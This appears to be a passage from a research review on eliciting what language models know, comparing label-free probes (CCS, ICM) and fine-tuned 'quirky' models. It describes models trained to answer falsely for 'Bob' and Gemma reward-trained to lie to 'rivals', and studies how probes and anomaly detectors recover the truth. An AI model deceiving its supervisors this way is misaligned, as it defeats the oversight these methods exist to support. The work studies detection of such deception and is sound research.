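| Model | Correct on companies, when Alice is always right | Correct on companies, when Alice avoids them |
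|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% |

With two choices, scores well below 50% mean that the models gave Alice's answer more often than the correct one. In Mistral, her answer was therefore more salient under prompting, while the correct answer was more salient in a search without labels. We would expect this if the model represents the right topic prominently and applies Alice's rule only when choosing its output.

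### Instructions that make truth easier to find

In the last of these experiments, Farquhar and colleagues added no rival feature. They asked Chinchilla to judge answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, using three versions of the prompt. One asked only whether the answer was true. Another first told the model to interpret questions literally, research them carefully and avoid common myths. The third described a "Professor Smith" who had been given those same instructions.

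The label-free methods, especially principal component analysis and k-means, were more accurate with the instructions than without them. Farquhar and colleagues argue that if these methods detected what the model knows, an instruction to read questions literally should make no difference. On T5-11B, accuracy was mostly near chance with every prompt.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the test with CommonClaim, another dataset that includes misconceptions, because they considered too many of the TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. These are their results for Mistral-7B:

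| Method | Plain question | With instructions | Instructions to Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Probe trained with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The instructions seem to matter more than the professor. They make truth easier to find without labels, but they probably don't add information about which claims are true, since the probe trained with labels does equally well with all three prompts. The salience of truth in a given model is therefore not fixed, because a few sentences in the prompt can raise it considerably. Cluster normalisation changed none of these results by more than one point.

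### From Alice to an unnamed supervisor

Farquhar and colleagues expect similar problems with future methods, even ones that check for more than consistency under negation. Anyone with reasonably coherent beliefs will usually accept a statement or its negation, but not both, so a feature that represents their beliefs would pass the same checks as truth. Unlike Burns, they expect many of these features, because a model can predict internet text better by representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in various superstitions.

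Their experiments support only part of this argument. They show that an opinion in the prompt can be more prominent than truth, at least in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but in ordinary fine-tuning the prompt doesn't include the labeller's opinion. When the prompt didn't mention Alice, the label-free methods classified film reviews accurately on Chinchilla, so no conflicting opinion was more prominent than the correct answer. This doesn't show that truth is more prominent than a typical reader's judgment, since the two agree on almost every review.

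Later methods find the correct answers more often. On TruthfulQA, for instance, the label-free method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for CCS. TruthfulQA's questions set truth against common misconceptions, but not against a particular supervisor's judgments.

Cluster normalisation would not remove a feature for an unnamed supervisor's judgment either. It removes the effects of things that both texts in a pair share, such as the word "Banana" or a sentence about Alice, but a supervisor feature would distinguish the "Yes" text from the "No" text, just as truth does. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate a model's knowledge from the knowledge of someone it is simulating.

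## Eliciting answers when another feature is more salient than truth

Unlike CCS, which looks for a direction in a model's activations, internal coherence maximization (ICM) looks for a set of labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) describes this method, which scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA. A base model labels a dataset, and researchers then fine-tune the model on its own labels, so a supervisor's mistakes never enter the training. ICM depends heavily on salience because, apart from a short description of the task, only what the model learned in pretraining determines which concept the labels follow.

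### Labels that predict one another

ICM scores a set of labels by how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For questions xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score for mutual predictability is

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

To get each probability, a researcher puts the other labelled examples in the prompt, adds xᵢ, and reads off the probability the model assigns to yᵢ as the next word. If the labels follow a concept the model has learned, the examples reveal that concept and make each label easy to predict.

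Giving every question the same label also makes the labels easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts I(D), the number of contradictions among the labels, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both being marked correct. The full score is U(D) = αP(D) − I(D), where α starts at 50.

Suppose the dataset contains four statements: "91 is prime," "91 is not prime," "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon," and "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon." The probabilities in this example are invented.

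| Labels follow | Labels in order | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | False, true, false, true | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 | −45 |
| Common misconceptions | True, false, true, false | 0.7 | −1.43 | 0 | −71 |
| No single concept | False, true, true, false | 0.5 | −2.77 | 0 | −139 |
| "True" every time | True, true, true, true | 0.9 | −0.42 | 4 | −25 |

The bottom row has two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair in both directions, so the row loses four points. It still gets the best score because that penalty is small when α is 50. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone leaves many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

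Among the labellings without contradictions, ICM chooses the true one here only because the invented probabilities make true labels easier to predict from one another. If labels that match misconceptions were easier for the model to predict from one another, ICM would label 91 as prime.

The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then picks a question, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions by trying each consistent combination of labels. If the score rises, it keeps the change. If the score falls, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. The search can revisit earlier questions, so it can correct bad starting labels. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

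*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why ICM and similar methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior and shows that choosing the most coherent answers amounts to choosing those with the shortest description under that prior. The paper proves that such methods succeed when the prior is close to the process that generated the data. In the earlier example with 1000-to-1 odds, ICM uses only the prior odds and no labels. A supervisor's mistakes therefore cannot reduce the odds in favor of truth, but if the prior favors another feature, there are no labels to correct it.

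### Comparison with true and human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on labels from different sources and measured their accuracy on new examples.

| Task | Dataset's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Judge answers to TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
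| Guess which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The dataset's own labels are correct answers in every row except the one about replies, where each label is one person's judgment. ICM did better than those human labels, but the test labels for that task were the majority vote of four people. ICM was therefore better at predicting typical human judgment, the kind of supervisor feature that pretraining should make salient. This result does not show that truth is more salient than human judgment.

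The blog posts are a better comparison, because people are poor at this task. Five annotators got about 60% of the test pairs right, and ICM got about 80%. If the most salient concept had been what people would guess, ICM should have made the same mistakes they did. However, people may guess too inconsistently for a model to learn a clear concept of their judgment.

To check whether the models were simply good at ignoring noise, Wen and colleagues also prompted them with randomly corrupted labels that were as accurate as ICM's. The ICM labels worked substantially better. ICM's mistakes are apparently less harmful because they fit the model's understanding of the task.

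### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not do. They imagined a person who likes any poem that mentions the sun, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". ICM used the base model Llama 3.1 70B to label which poem was better, and its labels were no more accurate than random guessing.

No method without labels could do this task, because the model has no information about the preference. The model can surely detect the word "sun", but its concept of a good poem doesn't depend on that word. The experiment shows that ICM won't pick up one annotator's personal preferences, which is reassuring if those preferences are mistakes. It doesn't test what happens when a mistaken concept is more salient to the model than the correct one.

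### Simpler methods and a leak in TruthfulQA

Later work casts doubt on how much of ICM's success comes from mutual predictability. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried simpler methods on the same datasets. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53–93% of the performance gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, but the examples show the model what kind of task it is doing.

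They then bootstrapped, using the model's predictions as the example labels in the next round of prompts, and removed contradictions between rounds. This closed 83–100% of the gap. Fine-tuning models on labels made this way closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples improved fine-tuning on correct labels by about ten percentage points, but mostly didn't improve the methods without labels.

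Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their run on the helpfulness task, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

They found a more specific problem with TruthfulQA, the dataset most relevant to human misconceptions. ICM's consistency check for this dataset uses the true labels to decide which answers must share a label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the check requires them to have the same label. A model that recognises London as obviously wrong then labels the other three correctly too. The 90.9% therefore probably overstates how well ICM separates truth from misconceptions.

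Success on these datasets also provides little evidence about competition between concepts, because none of them contains a widespread feature more salient than the right answer. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that such methods may fail when consistent, salient human beliefs are wrong. A researcher who mentored follow-up work made a similar point in the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, and wanted to see tests in which "an AI knows very well what the humans want to hear" but believes something else.

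### A professor, exclamation marks and the past tense

Canavan and colleagues built datasets with competing features to test this weakness. They used Llama 3.1 8B without post-training. In the first dataset, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the model had to judge whether the first was more correct than the second. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and did one of three things to it:

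- They added a sentence to the prompt in which the user is unsure but reports a professor's answer, which matches the chosen solution.
- They changed its punctuation, for example by replacing full stops with exclamation marks.
- They rewrote it in the past or future tense.

The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the altered punctuation, and most stayed within 2 points with the altered tense.

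These drops understate how often a method follows the added feature, because the feature points to the correct solution half the time. If a method is right on 80% of the original problems and then follows the professor on a random third of them, it will be right on half of that third and 80% of the rest, or 70% overall. A 10-point drop can therefore mean that the professor determines a third of the answers. By the same arithmetic, a 2-point drop means that tense determines only one in 15.

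Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer lowers performance the most because it is the most salient of the three features. But unlike exclamation marks and verb tenses, a professor's answer is also evidence about the truth, since professors in the pretraining text usually get school maths right. A model estimating which solution is correct should therefore give that answer some weight. Some of the drop could come from the model using truth but giving the professor's answer too much weight, rather than from it using another concept instead of truth.

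### Political leaning instead of correctness

The second dataset, LIAR, partly avoids this problem. It consists of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each with one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated, so knowing that a statement is left-wing does not help predict whether it is correct.

Canavan and colleagues gave the model each statement with a claim that it was either politically left-wing or factually correct. When the claim was about politics, every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness, as they should. Nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better when the claim was about correctness.

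Ignorance might explain part of this failure. A model can often infer a statement's leaning from its wording, but checking a claim about a state's budget, for example, requires facts that an 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned. To distinguish ignorance from low salience, one has to compare each method with a probe trained on correct labels. If that probe also does badly, the activations contain little information about correctness.

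A probe that separates left-wing from right-wing statements also may not detect a supervisor feature. A probe trained without labels doesn't indicate which side is correct, so it could represent the topic or tone of a statement rather than what a partisan would believe.

The third dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from news sites. The researchers asked whether a comment had one property, such as being sexually explicit, while other comments were toxic. With nearly every method, the answers matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

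### What the different methods achieved

The methods differ mainly in where they get their information about truth. Prompting uses the difference between the log-probabilities of the answers "true" and "false", with or without examples in the prompt. CCS and principal component analysis use only the unlabelled data.

Easy-to-hard training uses correct labels from an easier task. Canavan and colleagues trained a linear probe on statements that one number is larger than another, then applied it to the harder datasets. Adding other simple datasets to the training made little difference in preliminary tests. They also trained a combined probe on the sum of the CCS loss on the hard data and a supervised loss on the number comparisons.

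Finally, they combined many probes into ensembles, hoping that at least some would follow truth even if the most prominent one didn't. An ensemble adds up the weighted scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. One scheme weights probes by consensus, giving a probe a weight of 1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on most examples and −1 otherwise. The other weights them by accuracy on the number comparisons, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on those comparisons gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a probe at chance.

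The table shows which property each method's answers matched when the prompt asked for correctness or sexual explicitness. "Toxicity" includes cases where the two properties were about equal.

| Method | Asked about correctness | Asked about sexual explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompting | Leaning | Sexual explicitness |
| CCS | Leaning | Toxicity |
| Top principal component | Leaning | Toxicity |
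| Easy-to-hard probe | Leaning | Toxicity |
| CCS with easy-to-hard training | Leaning | Toxicity |
| Ensemble of random probes | Leaning | Toxicity |
| Ensemble of principal components | Correctness | Toxicity |

Each of the two exceptions works on one dataset and fails on the other, so a developer without correct labels would not know which to choose. Cluster normalisation had helped Laurito and colleagues with Alice's opinions about films, but it did not appreciably improve CCS or principal component analysis when the prompt included the professor's answer.

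The easy-to-hard probe's failure is the most relevant to supervision. On political statements, its answers matched political leaning better than truth. Its training labels were all correct, so a supervisor's mistakes could not have caused this. Evidently, a few correct labels on easy questions do not guarantee that a probe will follow truth on harder ones.

### Salience as an explanation

Canavan and colleagues measured salience only to prompts and probes. They did not fine-tune any models or test weak-to-strong methods, which train a stronger model on a weaker one's labels. A model's labels might track leaning under a probe but correctness after fine-tuning on a few hundred labels. They also used bootstrapped prompting as a substitute for ICM, since it takes less compute and often produces labels of similar accuracy.

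The explanation is also circular. Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that the methods followed the professor's answer because it is highly salient, but the evidence that it is highly salient is that the methods followed it. If verb tense had caused the largest drop, the same reasoning would have led to the conclusion that tense was the most salient feature. The hypothesis fits any result, so it can't predict which feature will cause the largest drop.

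This objection only partly applies to the political statements. Many different methods picked up leaning rather than correctness, whichever of the two the prompt asked for. Something about the model and the dataset consistently favours leaning, so one could reasonably predict that another simple probe would pick it up too. But we still can't tell from this what that something is, or which feature a probe would pick up on a new dataset.

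### Measuring salience separately

To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to measure the salience of each feature first and then predict which one the methods will find. They could measure salience using the description length from the first section, which *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes as a measure of how much effort it takes to extract a property from a model's representations. For the political statements, a researcher would train one series of probes on labels for leaning and another on labels for correctness, and compare the two lengths. If the length for correctness were shorter, the fact that the methods find leaning instead would count against the salience explanation.

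Cruz and colleagues measured description lengths in this way for the features in their reinforcement learning experiments. Across the feature pairs in the task of writing positive or negative text, the misleading feature's description length ranged from about a fifth to more than five times the target's. This range makes it possible to check whether models rely on the target more often when it is relatively easier to extract.

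Another test, in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023), used only prompts. It gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples that fitted two features equally well. In one prompt, the examples labelled 1 were all positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were all negative restaurant reviews. It then measured how often the models' answers followed each feature in 1,200 cases where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

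The models strongly preferred sentiment to the type of review. But on yes-or-no questions about a passage, the original GPT-3 tended to follow shallow features, such as whether all the question's words appeared in the passage, rather than the correct answer. So in at least one older base model, word overlap was more salient than the correct answer. A version with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) preferred the correct answer.

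Si and colleagues also found that instructions had little effect on the original GPT-3. Telling it which feature to use raised its use of that feature by 1.6 points on average for one of the two features and lowered it by 2.4 points for the other. For the instruction-tuned version, the gains were 12.2 and 24.2 points. The weak effect on the original model may help explain why Canavan and colleagues' base model kept following leaning when the prompt asked about correctness. Replacing the labels 1 and 0 with words that named the intended feature, such as "positive" and "negative", worked better, increasing the original GPT-3's use of that feature by about 12 to 16 points.

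The same design could compare truth with a supervisor's judgment. The examples would be statements the supervisor judges correctly, and the test statements would be ones the supervisor gets wrong. The examples should not mention the supervisor, because a stated opinion would make the supervisor's judgment easier to find. A researcher could then check whether the model's preference in this test predicts what CCS finds in its activations or what it learns from fine-tuning.

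Even an accurate prediction would not show that salience causes the outcome. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this about their finding that models prefer features that were easy to extract before fine-tuning. They suggest that training a model on a related task first could change how easily it can extract a feature. For the political statements, one could train a model on fact-checking and confirm that correctness has become easier to extract. If CCS then followed correctness instead of political leaning, that would be good evidence that low salience had caused the original failure.

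## Reading truth from models trained to answer falsely

A researcher can also begin with the outcome that developers want to avoid, a model that has already learned to repeat someone's mistakes. If its activations still contain a truth feature, a probe might recover the right answers even though the model gives wrong ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 models to test this. Each was meant to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. (This Alice has nothing to do with the film expert in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues.)

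### Bob's rules

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, one set at a time. Questions that named Alice came with correct labels. Questions that named Bob came with labels from a fixed rule that produces fairly plausible mistakes. These are five of the rules:

| Question | Bob says yes if |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's most populous city |
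| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Its longitude is east of Greenwich |
| Did this person write this book? | The person's first name matches the author's |
| Is this review positive? | It contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Is this sum correct? | Its first digit is one higher than it should be |

For example, Bob thinks that Los Angeles is the capital of California and that 24 + 31 = 65. He takes a region's largest city to be its capital, which is often correct, so he is right about many other capitals. This makes him similar to a supervisor with predictable misconceptions, except that the prompt names him and the model also learns from Alice, who is always right.

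Mallen and colleagues mostly fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed. They chose it to change the base model as little as possible.

### Three ways to hold two sets of answers

Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered three hypotheses about how a model might represent what Alice and Bob would say.

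If knowledge is context-dependent, the model represents a persona's answers only when that persona is in the prompt. It might have a single feature for "what the person in this prompt would say", or a separate feature for each persona that stays inactive elsewhere. Either way, nobody could read the right answers directly from the activations while the model answers as Bob.

If the model's knowledge is context-independent, it represents both Alice's and Bob's answers in every prompt, and the name only determines which it outputs. A probe could then read Alice's answers in Bob's prompts.

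The "Chameleon" hypothesis is that only the truth, or the view of some typical persona, is present in every context, and the model adjusts it to suit the prompt. This is similar to the suggestion in the cookie discussion that a network computes an average opinion by the middle layers and then corrects it for the speaker. Mallen and colleagues thought pretraining might produce this asymmetry if a few personas account for much of the knowledge in the training text. A probe would then find the truth only if the typical persona tends to be right.

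Fitting a probe on one persona's prompts and applying it to the other's helps to separate these hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Fitted on Alice's prompts, applied to Bob's | Fitted on Bob's prompts, applied to Alice's |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent | Does not reliably give Alice's answers | Does not reliably give Bob's answers |
| Context-independent | Gives Alice's answers | Gives Bob's answers |
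| Chameleon | Gives Alice's answers, if the central persona is truthful | Does not reliably give Bob's answers |

### What probes found in Bob's prompts

Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe to each layer using up to 4,000 of Alice's examples, then tested it on Bob's prompts. They scored it only on questions that Alice and Bob answer differently, to see whose answers it matched. On these questions, an AUROC of 1 means the probe matches Alice's answers, and 0 means it matches Bob's.

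In the middle layers, the probes usually matched Alice's answers, although the model was about to give Bob's. In later layers, they sometimes matched Bob's. The choice of layer matters, and a developer would have to make it without knowing which of the model's answers are false. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe got at least 95% of the way from chance to its best score on Alice's prompts. If the best AUROC was 0.90, for instance, they used the earliest layer that reached 0.88.

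They then measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each probe closed, using AUROC for predicting the truth. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The share recovered is (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor), so a probe that only matches the floor scores zero.

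A harder test mimics the situation of a developer who can label only easy questions. The probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on predicting the right answers to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The measure of difficulty depended on the subject. Sums with larger numbers counted as harder, as did questions about the authors of books with fewer reader ratings.

| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
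|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| Top principal component of contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

Logistic regression is the standard way to fit a linear probe, while difference in means uses the direction from the average false example to the average true one. The best result on the hard questions was an AUROC of 0.79, which is 75% of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. This share tended to rise with the capability of the base model.

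Information about the correct answers was almost intact in the model's activations on Bob's prompts. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on correct labels from these prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the last layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The remaining difficulty is finding the right direction without correct labels from Bob's prompts.

These averages combine very different results across subjects. On the hard questions, the best method recovered 92% of the gap for hemispheres and for reviews, but only 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. The figures for capitals and authors mean little because the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, which left only a small gap between the floor and the ceiling.

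The results also depended on how the prompts were worded. The main experiments used one prompt template for each subject. When Mallen and colleagues varied the templates for Mistral 7B, the average share fell from 63% to 41%, and the share for CCS fell from 67% to about zero. The average rose back to 61% when they put the varied text into a standard format that ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. In experiments by Laurito and colleagues, instructions had a similar effect.

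CCS needs no labels, so it could train on all the questions, including Bob's, but this lowered its share on the hard ones from 54% to 15%. The one advantage of CCS and principal component analysis over probes trained with labels was that they rarely switched to Bob's answers. If they did well on Alice's easy questions, they usually did well on Bob's hard ones. A probe trained with labels could do equally well on Alice's questions and then match either persona's answers on Bob's.

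Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment on Mamba, a recurrent network with 2.8 billion parameters, and on a transformer of similar size. Difference-in-means probes trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones had an average AUROC of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. On questions about squaring numbers, Mamba's own answers to Alice's hard questions had an AUROC of 0.77, while no probe got above 0.52 on Bob's. So a model can be fairly good at a task even when probes trained on the easy questions do little better than chance on the hard ones.

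### Noticing that something has changed

Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection, a less ambitious method that flags answers the model seems to have produced in an unusual way but doesn't supply the right ones. They fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, and treated new examples as more suspicious the further they lay from it. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

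Later work is less encouraging. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many kinds of detector. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The method also relies on the model switching between two ways of answering, so there would be no switch to detect in a model that predicts the supervisor's judgment on every question, easy or hard.

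### Which hypothesis the results favour

The middle-layer results count against context-dependent knowledge, because Alice's answers were readable in prompts that didn't mention her. By themselves, they don't distinguish between the other two hypotheses, which both predict this result.

The reverse test favours context-independent knowledge over the Chameleon hypothesis. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers on his prompts also gave Bob's answers on Alice's prompts, even though the model answered correctly there. Mallen and colleagues take the two results together as evidence that the model represents knowledge independently of who is in the prompt.

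That evidence is weaker than it looks for the claim that the model represents Bob's answers. His rules depend on ordinary features of a question, such as whether a city is the largest in its region or whether a review contains the word "wonderful". A base model may represent these features in any prompt because they help it predict text, so a probe could reproduce Bob's answers without the model storing anything about Bob. The switch to Bob's answers in later layers is also what we would expect if the model starts from the truth and adjusts it.

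A causal experiment could help settle this. If the model computes Bob's answers by adjusting the true answers, changing its representation of Alice's answer in one of Bob's prompts should change the model's answer to that prompt. Mallen and colleagues proposed this test but left it for future work.

The evidence about truth is more solid, partly because of how some prompts are worded. Four of the 12 sets ask what the character thinks, as in "Does Bob think that Lima is in the Northern hemisphere?" If Bob thinks so, "yes" is the correct answer, even though Lima is in the southern hemisphere. The probes' success on the hemisphere questions shows that they were detecting something about the world rather than whether the model's answer described Bob correctly.

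Neither result shows that pretraining made truth more salient than Bob's judgment. Every model was trained on Alice's labels to answer correctly in some prompts, which may have strengthened the truth feature. Mallen and colleagues also doubt that a base model represents every persona's knowledge at all times, since its activations have limited room. Their models had to represent only two personas, so even if Bob's rules are always readable, a real supervisor's peculiar misconceptions might be missing from a model's activations on most prompts.

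### A secret bit for allies and rivals

Mallen and colleagues noticed that on Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe trained on those prompts could be detecting either. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this ambiguity with a game in which a model learns a secret bit (0 or 1) and an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model is supposed to tell the ally the bit and the rival the opposite.

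In the main version, the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) gives the value of the bit. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and specifies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters change on every trial, so a probe can't predict the bit from the letter the model is about to write.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
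| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher fits one probe to the secret bit and another to the expected answer, using only ally trials. Both probes receive the same activations with the same labels, so they end up with the same weights. The researcher can't tell from the training data whether to call the result a truth probe or an expected-answer probe. Testing it on more ally trials doesn't help, because the two labels agree there too.

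On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite, so a truth probe should score trials with a bit of 1 higher, and an expected-answer probe should do the reverse. In an invented example, two trials with a bit of 1 score 0.9 and 0.4, and two with a bit of 0 score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four pairs with one trial of each kind, the trial with a bit of 1 scores higher in three. The AUROC is therefore 0.75 for truth and 0.25 for the expected answer.

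Each pair counts towards one AUROC or the other, and a tie counts as half towards each, so the two always sum to one. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is therefore the same finding as an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer, and it does not show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

### From 0.006 to 1.000

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, to train Google's openly released Gemma-2-9B to play the game. The model earned 1 point for a true answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false one. With a rival, it earned 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a true one. In three separate training runs, the model learned to answer every rival falsely.

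At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. So the bit could still be decoded from them, and the ally-trial probe ranked rival trials almost exactly backwards.

The reversal happened late in the model. In one run, the ally-fitted probe read the bit perfectly at earlier layers, but it began to fail around layer 26 of 42, where its AUROC was 0.354, and from layer 29 onwards its AUROC was zero. This matches the pattern Mallen and colleagues found, in which middle layers followed the truth and later layers were more likely to follow the output.

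In four reward-trained models, the directions of the better and worse probes lay 54 to 58 degrees apart at the last layer. Reversing the worse probe's sign would give a direction 180 degrees away and rank ally trials backwards, so the better probe isn't just a reversed copy. A linear probe also can't get all four rows of the table right from the expected answer and the speaker's identity alone, for the same reason that combining two features could identify Noor's beliefs in at most three of four cases. The better probe has to use something else in the activations.

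Whether an ally-fitted probe follows the truth or the expected answer varies from one model to another:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, following instructions | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
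| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with the usual settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The bottom two models had not learned the game. They gave every rival the same answer, which was wrong about half the time because the bit was random. Their ally-fitted probes followed the truth, possibly because the models' answers to rivals no longer depended on the bit. The two Llama models started from the same weights and differed only in training settings, so these settings alone can determine which concept a probe follows.

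### Frozen and refitted probes

To test whether a prompt or training has changed what a model represents, researchers can fit a new probe for each condition or use one frozen probe for all of them. Jayabahu compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, without further training, by giving the model 15 differently worded instructions about rivals. In this version, the model answered with the digit itself.

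The frozen probe was fitted on ally trials with the standard instruction. Its AUROC for truth stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials with the other 14 wordings. For probes refitted on each wording's ally trials, the AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A researcher who saw only the refitted probes could conclude that some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth.

The gap between the probes was widest under the most forceful instruction, which told the model to apply the rule to every rival without exception. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Perfect accuracy on ally trials, where the truth and the expected answer agree, therefore did not indicate that the probes would classify rival trials in almost opposite ways.

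Differences in the model's behaviour don't explain the spread either. With another wording, the model answered rivals falsely about 80% of the time, as before, but the refitted probe scored 0.998.

Freezing a probe is not always safer than refitting it. Jayabahu also fitted probes on both kinds of trial in the original game, froze them, and applied them to a version in which the model had to work out the bit. On the reward-trained Gemma model, the frozen probes' AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000 by layer 24. Reporting both frozen and refitted results at least shows whether a difference could come from the probe.

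### What the game leaves open

The prompt states the secret bit, so a probe that scores 1.000 may only be detecting a copy of the prompt. To address this, Jayabahu's other version of the game gives the lengths of two queues and a rule such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q", so the model has to compare the lengths to find the bit. In a Gemma model that followed instructions, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was detecting something the model had worked out.

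But that model played unreliably, answering allies correctly on 73% of trials and rivals falsely on 55%. Three attempts to teach the harder game by reinforcement learning failed, so nobody has shown the jump from 0.006 to 1.000 for a fact that the model had to infer.

The comparison was also uneven, because the probe fitted on both kinds of trial had 700 examples and the ally-fitted one had about 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The result shows that the bit was recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels and how much from the extra data.

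A probe can also read a bit that the model doesn't use. Adding the better probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, even in large amounts, made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In the Gemma model that followed instructions, the same method at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers on trials with a bit of 1 between 37% and 52%. The ally-fitted direction, which was worse for reading the truth, moved it between 16% and 93%.

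### The same ambiguity without training to answer falsely

The problem also appears in ordinary post-trained models. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer maths problems and questions about actors, then judge their own answers. Lu compared these judgements with whether the answers were correct. The informative cases are right answers that a model rejects and wrong answers that it accepts, such as 197 for 14 × 14.

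Lu built a direction by taking the average activation for right answers that the model accepts and subtracting the average for wrong answers that it rejects. A truth probe should rank right answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it accepts. Beyond the early layers, Lu's direction usually ranked the accepted wrong answers higher, following the model's own judgement of the answers.

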